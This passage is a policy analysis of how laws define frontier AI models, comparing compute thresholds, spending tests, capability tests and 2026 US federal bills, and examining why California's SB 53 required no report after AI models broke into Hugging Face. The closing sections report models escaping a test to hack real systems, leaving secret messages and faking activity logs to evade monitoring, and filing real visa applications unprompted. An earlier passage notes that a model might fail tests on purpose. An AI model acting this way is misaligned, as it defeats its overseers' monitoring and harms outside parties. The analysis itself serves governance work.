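| California SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Computing cost above $100 million |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 | Computing cost above $100 million; distilled models from $5 million |
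| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | 10^26 | Broadly as in California |
| South Korea's enforcement decree, 2026 | 10^26 | How the model is used; officials may also designate models |

### Most countries use words instead

Outside the United States, these numbers are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 19 countries and the EU as they stood on 30 July 2026. It excluded the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Of the 101 documents that dealt with general-purpose AI or its particular risks, only 42 defined general-purpose AI or an equivalent term.

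They sorted the definitions by how each brings a model into scope:

- It matches a written description.
- It exceeds a number, such as an amount of compute or a count of parameters.
- Somebody uses it in a particular setting.
- A public authority has designated it.
- It produces a particular kind of content, such as text or images.

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one definition. Fifteen of them relied entirely on a written description, the kind of content, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also used a numerical threshold, and only they let officials designate a model. South Korea alone added a test based on use. Schwab and colleagues call the numerical approach "capability-based", but that label is slightly misleading for compute, which measures what a developer put into a model and not what the model can do.

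Definitions seem more likely to include a number when they are legally binding. Only four of the seventeen jurisdictions define such models in binding law. Two of them, the EU and South Korea, use a number, and none of the thirteen without a binding definition does. This makes sense because vague wording does little harm in a strategy paper but can expose a company to a fine under a statute. However, four is a very small group, and the twenty jurisdictions are not a representative sample of the world. The other two, Australia and Brazil, also show that a binding rule can do without a number if it applies to someone other than the developer. Australia's rule covers suppliers of online services, and Brazil's covers the courts' own use of AI.

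The countries in the survey have another reason not to use a compute threshold. Schwab and colleagues chose only places where no local developer had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations, according to published estimates. Mistral and Cohere, the best-known developers in France and Canada, were both below it. South Korea's threshold therefore applied to no Korean company's model when the survey closed, and could cover only foreign developers or future Korean models. The EU's lower threshold could already apply to a European company.

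## Developers, capabilities and research activity as the object

A compute threshold measures one training run, so it does not reflect everything a company does. The company may train dozens of models, combine several in one product and use others to write code for the next generation. Some advisers and legislators would therefore regulate the company. Others would regulate models based on what they can do, and one of the newest federal proposals also covers the research itself.

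### The company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that much of the danger lies in how a developer works. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build its own models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent this. Duties that concern only a company's models would not address these faults in the company itself.

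Models can also be more dangerous in combination than individually. Suppose a developer's best model works well as an independent agent but contains no secret information about biological weapons, while a much weaker model contains some. Each might pass a safety review by itself, but the risk comes from connecting them, and whether that happens depends on the company's internal controls.

The paper compares how American regulators treat drug companies and banks. They approve drugs one at a time, because once a pill has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous. They supervise banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. AI services are more like banking, since developers keep changing them and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them. The comparison works less well for a model whose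 parameters anyone can download, because supervising the company can affect its decision to publish the model but not what other people do with their copies.

The paper's sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Legislators could change the amount or count only spending on computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a test to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models.

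A spending test also avoids some awkward questions about models derived from other models. Suppose a regulated model discovers a more efficient architecture, and its developer uses that architecture to train a new model with far fewer operations. Drafters of a compute threshold have to decide whether the law should cover the new model too, whereas a spending test covers the developer either way.

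Drafters still have to specify which research counts. The sample clause refers to models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", the kind of comparison that Schuett found vague. A carmaker that spends $1.5 billion on driverless cars would presumably fall outside the clause, but this is less clear if the company also trains a general model to talk to passengers. The ambiguity is tolerable while only five to ten American companies work at the frontier, because it is clear what those companies are trying to build.

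The more serious objection is that a small company can sometimes build a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by distilling a larger one. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately exempt small companies, partly because regulators have limited time and expertise. They also think the main task for now is to learn about new dangers, which is a good reason to start with the companies that spend the most. The case for starting there is weaker if the law is meant to prevent harm, because methods that cost a billion dollars one year may be much cheaper a few years later.

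### Spending tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that combines the company with the compute threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, defines a frontier developer much as California's SB 53 does, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Two higher tiers depend on money, counted over the previous 36 months and including affiliated companies:

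- A *large* frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A *very large* one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Massachusetts Democrat who co-led the bill. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. Licensed private bodies called independent verification organizations would also assess the governance and models of very large developers. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, a Republican supporter, said that tying coverage to research spending would let smaller innovators keep growing without one-size-fits-all mandates.

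The table applies three tests to four imaginary developers. The amounts are per year and have stayed the same for three years.

| Developer | Carnegie sample clause | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $2 billion on general AI research, sells nothing, has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Lighter duties | Lowest tier |
| Spends $2 billion, earns $1 billion, combines many models that each took less than 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
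| Spends $400 million, earns $100 million, has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 | Not covered | Lighter duties | Large |
| Spends $30 million, has distilled a very capable model with 5 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Most oddly, a laboratory with no customers that spends $6 billion in three years stays in FRONTIER's lowest tier because it earns nothing, even though such a laboratory may be doing the most ambitious research. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would cover this laboratory. The spending test alone would have protected start-ups, if that was the drafters' aim, since few start-ups can spend $1 billion.

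FRONTIER's duties also focus more on models than the Carnegie argument would imply. In its framework, a company must explain how it secures unpublished model weights (parameters), but that requirement doesn't mention the secret training methods that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan. But the framework must also cover the decision to use a model internally, so a company could not ignore a model just because it didn't plan to release it.

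### What a model can do

Legislators worry about what models can do, so the most direct definition would name those capabilities. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that she came to support an earlier federal draft because of the cyber capabilities Anthropic had announced for its model Mythos. The draft still identified models by compute and developers by revenue.

A capability-based definition would need a list of dangerous abilities, a test for each and a score above which the law applies. To test for hacking, evaluators might put a model in a simulated company network and count how many machines it takes over without help. To test for biological risk, they might give two groups of non-experts the same laboratory tasks, let only one group use the model, and compare how far each group gets. The law would cover any model that scored high enough, even if it was cheap to train. That would include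 the distilled model in the table, which the other definitions do not cover.

Somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. If only developers of covered models must test, a developer that never tests has no duties. Requiring everyone to test would mean that even two people fine-tuning a translation model must run a biological weapons evaluation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties, or not to disclose them. The public depends on these developers for much of what it knows about the risks. A general duty to test would remove the reason not to look, but a developer could still test half-heartedly. Although a high score proves that a model has an ability, a model may score low only because the testers prompted it badly, and one that can deceive its developer might even fail on purpose.

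Dangerous abilities are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Test results therefore come too late to trigger early protection against theft, whereas a compute threshold can trigger it in time.

Compute or spending can solve much of this if it determines who has to test, and the test results determine what happens next. Heim and Koessler proposed using compute this way, and FRONTIER partly does the same. A large developer must identify the risk thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic, then take the results into account when deciding whether to release it. Officials would set minimum requirements for the framework. This seems the most workable use of capability tests, but it gives up their main attraction, because nobody has to test a dangerous model that took little compute or money to develop.

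Any such test also depends on who is available to run it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that CAISI's staffing would limit how effective the requirement could be. It thought government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since they would have about five frontier laboratories to cover. Under a pure capability definition, the testers would need still more capacity, because they would also have to check developers that turned out not to be covered.

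### Research as the regulated activity

The best argument for regulating research activity is that leading developers are trying to automate much of their own AI research. If they succeed, models may improve faster than outsiders can evaluate them, and most of the important decisions will come before there is a product to review. A model with a hidden fault could also spread that fault well beyond itself by helping to train its successor or monitor the company's security.

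The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the first federal bill to address this directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI require companies to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

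It is hard to say where automated research begins. An engineer may accept one line of code from an AI assistant, an agent may run fifty experiments overnight and report the results, or an agent may choose the experiments itself and use the results to change the next model before anyone reads them. All three use AI to speed up AI research, but only the last comes close to what the draft's supporters fear, and a laboratory can move from one to the next without clearly deciding to. Human oversight can also become a formality, as it can when officers approve long lists of targets.

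A proposal from November 2026 would instead measure how a company divides its computing between research and customers. A developer that uses 300,000 of its 500,000 chips for training and experiments has a research share of 60%. If AI agents made its experiments much more productive, it would have a reason to move chips from paying customers to research. A rise in the share to 85% could give officials months of warning before a new model appeared, and chip use is easier to measure than the quality of judgement.

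The share alone would be misleading, though. If the developer grew to 5 million chips and kept the same division, it would have ten times as much computing for research and still report 60%. Its employees' coding agents may run on the same servers as its customers' chatbots, so only account records would separate the two. Some of those customers may also be AI laboratories. Nor does the share show whether people or agents are running the experiments. It seems useful as a figure companies must report along with the totals, but much less useful as a limit.

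Some proposals would also regulate testing. After OpenAI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add provisions on containing AI to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

### The federal texts of 2026

The sequence began in June with the Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan had agreed to support. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer largely followed those in California, New York and Illinois, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Every large developer would have needed assessments by a private body licensed by CAISI, according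 to an explanatory document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A month later, FRONTIER limited those assessments to its very large tier, so fewer companies would have faced them.

By December the proposals had become stricter. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models, though it still contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would require a licence for each advanced model before release. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release.

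| Text | Object | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Frontier models and their developers | Compute and revenue, largely as in state laws | Congress sets the definitions; bodies licensed by CAISI assess large developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Frontier developers, in three tiers | 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending | Congress sets the numbers; a Commerce Department official may raise them but not lower them |
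| FRONTIER Act, December revision | Advanced models | Release | Independent bodies evaluate; a new Commerce regulator oversees them; the government may block a model |
| MONITOR Act, December | Advanced models | Release, which needs approval | Independent bodies evaluate; a Commerce regulator grants the licence |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Frontier models and the research behind them | Internal use, release and pace of development | Government evaluators test; CAISI sets limits; the Commerce Secretary may block a model |

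MONITOR and SAFE would treat a model that is never released differently. If a developer used such a model only to design its successor, MONITOR would not require a release licence, but SAFE would require evaluators to test the model before the developer used it.

### Officials choose the models

While Congress considered these bills, the Trump administration was already reviewing models before release. By October 2026 it had still not disclosed which models the framework covered. In effect, a model is covered if officials decide that it is. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licences as largely a formal version of this practice.

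The advocacy group ARI (2026) complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". Without known criteria, a developer cannot tell in advance whether to plan for a review or how to pass one. Officials could also favour one company over another, and outsiders would have no standard for proving it. The few largest laboratories can probably manage the uncertainty because they can ask officials. The next-largest companies are worse off, because they may not learn that a model is covered until they are ready to launch it.

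Supporters of designation can reply that it is fast. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and changes to FRONTIER's thresholds would have to wait at least 180 days after publication. By contrast, Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that the White House's SI Force had recently given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Officials who can designate a model directly can also respond to a surprising test result without first proving that the model crossed a numerical threshold. Without such a threshold, companies also cannot design models to stay just below it.

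Speed is a good reason to let officials choose which models to review, but not to keep their criteria secret. The EU and South Korea also let officials designate models, and the AI Act lists what the Commission should consider when it does so. Publishing a similar list would not slow an American review, and developers who disagreed with a decision would know which criteria to address in their objections.

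## Does training compute find the models that matter?

The American state laws on frontier models define which models they cover by the number of operations used in training, and don't let officials choose. If that number tracks danger well enough, models below the threshold should be clearly weaker than those above it, and the group above should stay small enough to supervise. Critics expect strong models to appear below the threshold while ordinary ones accumulate above it. Most of the available evidence concerns general ability, which is only a proxy for danger.

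### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 operations. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Epoch first estimated the largest training run of each future year from the money spent on chips, the computing power each dollar buys and the length of the run. On past trends, the largest run grows about 4.6-fold a year. Epoch then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one roughly as they were between 2010 and 2024, and that the number of notable models would grow by 18% a year. It drew random samples from that spread and counted how many exceeded each threshold. The count rises quickly because the threshold is fixed while the spread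 moves upwards. In a year when the largest run takes 10^28 operations, any model that uses more than 1% as many is above 10^26.

The projection depends on investment and on how many companies compete. If spending stalls, Epoch expects about 10 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If AI is very profitable and many developers compete, it expects about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. These figures include only publicly known models that are notable, for example because they set a record or have many users. Epoch also counts all versions built on one training run as a single model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

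Later data do not settle whether the projection of 30 was right, because the leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI has to infer many figures from benchmark scores, and in its own checks these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The method also assumes that stronger models used more compute, so its estimates can't be used to test that assumption.

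The record is clearer at 10^25. Epoch found 33 public models above that threshold and could not rule out another 22. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) dates the count to June 2025 and attributes the 33 models to 12 developers. GPT-4 was the first, in March 2023, so in little more than two years the group outgrew the 10 to 20 models that the EU's advisers thought a threshold should cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which relies mainly on Epoch's data, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

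### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had used considerably fewer operations than that, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms.

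According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving out the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but lowered the estimate in the same discussion. Nesov also noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above 10^26.

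Even so, the disclosure casts doubt on the idea that models below the threshold are clearly weaker. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, so a law with a threshold of 10^26 covers a model from early 2025 but not some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer under California's SB 53 because of its larger models. But the law requires a transparency report before release only for frontier models, so the requirement would not apply to a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations.

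### Better training methods

Developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations by improving their data or the model's design. Patel and Han (2026) measured both effects in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a publicly known training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

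The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute used in 2019 to get the same result, an improvement of about 1.9-fold a year. Epoch cites estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, and Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* reports that efficiency often doubles every 16 months. The table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for the compute needed for a given result to fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25.

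| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | 1.7-fold | 4.4 years |
| Lowest estimate cited by Epoch AI | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years |
| Highest estimate cited by Epoch AI | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years |

Patel and Han's runs used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the American threshold. Their result could be wrong in either direction for large models. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare. But Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones.

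Progress may also have sped up recently. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs can also lower the loss, so better methods may not explain all of the faster fall. Gains in capability test scores have not sped up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

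### Gains after pretraining

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, which measures how well the original model predicted text. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes a larger gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small differences mean little, but this 22-point gap is more than twice the 10-point gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

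These comparisons are a strong argument against counting only pretraining. They are weaker evidence against SB 53's threshold, which also counts reinforcement learning, because OpenAI has not published o3's total compute.

Pretraining loss would not be an adequate replacement for compute either. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories use loss, among other measurements, to set common limits on their progress. Loss reflects improvements in efficiency, which a count of operations misses. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) objects that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A laboratory that had reached its loss limit would have a reason to use more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

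Distillation separates ability from training size in a different way. Suppose a large "teacher" model has a trillion parameters and took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It writes two trillion tokens of examples for a "student" with 8 billion parameters. By the usual rules of thumb, with two operations per parameter to write a token and six to train on one:

Writing the examples: 2 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 operations

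Training the student: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 9.6 × 10^22 operations

Even if the law counts both, the student's total is about 4.1 × 10^24 operations, below the American and European thresholds. The student will usually be weaker than its teacher, though it may be far stronger than other models of its size. Maldonado mentions other ways to derive a cheaper model from a strong one, such as *pruning*, which removes some of the strong model's parameters.

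A model's users can also get better results by using more computing power for each answer. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long text before it replies, and a program can have it generate many solutions and keep the best. For a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token, a 500-token reply needs about 2 × 10^14 operations, while 100,000 tokens of reasoning need about 4 × 10^16, or 200 times as many. Training compute is the same in both cases, so a threshold based on it does not reflect the added capability if extra reasoning lets the model find a software flaw that it would otherwise miss.

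Reasoning models seem to have sped up progress. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. That timing does not prove the cause, but it is consistent with the examples from Anthropic and OpenAI.

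### Hooker's early critique

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made many of these objections in a July 2024 paper, "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, that small models often outperformed older and much larger ones, and that counting training operations missed gains from later training and from compute used to generate answers. She expected the thresholds then in use to fail to reduce risk, and recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

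Hooker's technical predictions have mostly held. Reasoning models became widespread within months, and Anthropic's disclosure confirmed that a model could advance the frontier with less than 10^26 operations. Hooker also thought policymakers overestimated how well anyone could predict abilities from scale, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but officials can't determine from a forecast of general strength whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

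It is harder to judge whether the thresholds have failed to reduce risk, because California's law mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents. McCandlish still describes compute as an important foundation of AI development, and a developer with better methods can usually get a stronger model by using more compute.

### The case for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this evidence. Heim and Koessler themselves treated compute as only a crude first filter. Defenders also argue that legislators can lower a threshold that misses too much, and that counting operations spares small firms the cost of finding out whether a law applies to them.

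Compute works well as a filter even as more models cross the threshold, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to file some documents and perhaps run some tests. It works much less well for the Claude models below 10^26, because a model that the filter misses never gets a closer look. Defenders of the filter therefore have to rely on lowering the threshold.

Anthropic has proposed lowering the compute threshold. When it supported SB 53, it described 10^26 operations as a starting point. In June 2026, it recommended a federal framework for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains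 models more efficiently than they do.

### From 10^26 to 10^25

Epoch's list from June 2025 gives a rough idea of what a tenfold reduction does when there is no test of company size.

| | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Models on Epoch's list | 2, one of them a speculative estimate | 33, including 8 with no numerical estimate |
| Their developers | xAI and Anthropic | 12 companies |
| Forecast | About 80 models by 2028 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
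| Computing cost of a run at the threshold, 2024 prices | About $70 million | About $7 million |

Some of the eight models without estimates, such as OpenAI's o3, may also have exceeded 10^26. If a law required one safety framework from each developer and one report on each model, the higher threshold would have produced at least two frameworks and two reports by mid-2025. The lower one would have produced 12 frameworks and 33 reports. A small office could read these documents, but it could not test 33 models thoroughly, and by 2028 it might have several times as many to test.

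The lower threshold would cover frontier models like the Claude models McCandlish described, if training them took more than 10^25 operations. It would also cover many models that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Epoch's list includes the video generators Sora and Veo, as well as Inflection-2, a 2023 language model that took about 10^25 operations to train and that newer models have long since surpassed.

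David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects mainly to the burden on small companies. In October 2026 he warned that Anthropic's draft bill, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November he argued that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

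That comparison exaggerates the gap in ability, since some frontier models used less than 10^26 operations. But Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 is no longer a good way to exempt small firms. At the rate of price decline that Heim and Koessler cite, a training run that cost $7 million in 2024 costs about $3.5 million in 2026, which many start-ups can afford. Anthropic's June framework would exempt such companies mainly through its revenue and spending tests, rather than through the number of operations.

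Lowering the threshold would also be a temporary fix. Based on the efficiency estimates above, a tenfold reduction would offset one and a half to four and a half years of progress. Legislators would then have to lower the threshold again, while growth in compute kept pushing more models above it.

For this reason, advisers have recommended opposite changes to the threshold. Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 so that officials would have fewer models to examine. Anthropic wants the threshold in American law lowered from 10^26 to 10^25 so that it covers capable models trained efficiently. A compute threshold alone cannot achieve both aims, but a low threshold combined with a test of company size can come closer, because the size test limits how many developers have to comply.

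That combination exempts some small developers of very large models. A start-up with revenue of $50 million and research spending of $400 million might train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It would have some duties under California's SB 53 but none under Anthropic's proposal. A small company that used 4 × 10^24 operations to distil a strong model would have no duties under either. Anthropic accepts in its framework that dangerous models may need less compute over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

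## Which risks each definition let regulators see

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had released only one of the models to the public, and it had reduced or switched off both models' usual safety restrictions for the test. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents.

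Frontier-model laws are meant to ensure that officials learn of events like this. California's SB 53 lists AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that led to the law. But California received no mandatory report, and the details became public because OpenAI chose to publish them.

### Why California received no report

Accounts differ on why SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law, told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Readers could easily mistake this for the law's well-known compute threshold. OpenAI then asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, which suggests that the law did not apply because the models were unfinished or unreleased. The California Assembly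 paper describes the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, which suggests instead that the break-in did not cause enough harm to require a report.

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, mostly supports the explanation based on harm.

Compute is the least likely reason. The models' hacking skill doesn't prove that they used more than 10^26 operations, because Anthropic's disclosure showed that strong models can stay below that number. But OpenAI asked for wider coverage of "frontier" models, which would have been pointless if its own models had used too little compute to be covered.

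The lack of a release does not explain it either. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others, but its definition of a *critical safety incident*, which a developer must report, doesn't mention release. The state's reporting form must include whether the incident involved internal use. One of the two models was public anyway. It is slightly unclear when unfinished models count, because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model halfway through training may not count until it passes that number, although the law covers its developer as soon as training starts.

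That leaves the definition of the incident itself, which has four alternatives.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, results in death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No; the conduct fits but the scale does not |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury | No; the models escaped, but with no reported injury |
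| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The conduct at Hugging Face fits the law's definition of catastrophic risk fairly well, since the definition includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control. But the definition covers only the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Property includes intangible property, so stolen data could count in principle. The office evidently did not think the losses came near $1 billion.

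Deception is the only alternative that requires no actual harm, and the office's position on it is open to challenge. According to Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like an attempt to defeat the developer's monitoring. The article describes SB 53 as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which would exclude anything that happened during OpenAI's test. But the statute's exception applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, which is different from falsifying logs.

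The deception would still have to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". One official could decide that it did because the models had got out and attacked a real company, while another could decide that it didn't because they seemed to be looking for information about a test and showed no sign of targeting, say, a power grid. The developer has to make this judgement before the state hears anything, because the 15 days it has to report start when it discovers a critical safety incident.

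A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every security breach involving an AI company. That limit is sensible for ordinary intrusions, since officials would learn little about a company's models from a report of stolen payroll records, but at Hugging Face the models carried out the intrusion.

Legislators added part of the harm requirement late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists limiting some critical safety incidents to those that "actually result in harm" among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported that the legislature had also weakened a duty to report hacking. That duty seems to have covered people hacking into a developer's model, so even a stronger version might not have required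 developers to report a model that hacks somebody else.

Large frontier developers must also regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that accepts both these summaries and incident reports. A summary covers what the company thinks could happen, but it need not describe any specific incident that has occurred.

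This result is awkward for a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. The absence of reports could mean that models are behaving well or that their misbehavior has not yet killed anyone. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

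### Proposals to widen the reporting duty

OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, published a request on 21 August for California to strengthen it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models in training or evaluation for serious incidents. It defined these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would change the law more than the reference to training would, because SB 53 already covers internal use. Conduct that could expose someone's data would count as an incident, without the actual injury that the law now requires.

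OpenAI's definition would probably cover three incidents disclosed by Anthropic that SB 53 would not. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which a test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), an Anthropic manager testified that the company's models got into the systems of real organisations, apparently treating them as part of the exercise. These cases fall outside SB 53 because they involved no reported injury and, on Anthropic's account, no deception of the developer.

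The other disclosure would fall outside both definitions. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) reports that a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Nobody's confidential information was at stake, but a regulator might reasonably want to know that a model had acted on a live government service without permission.

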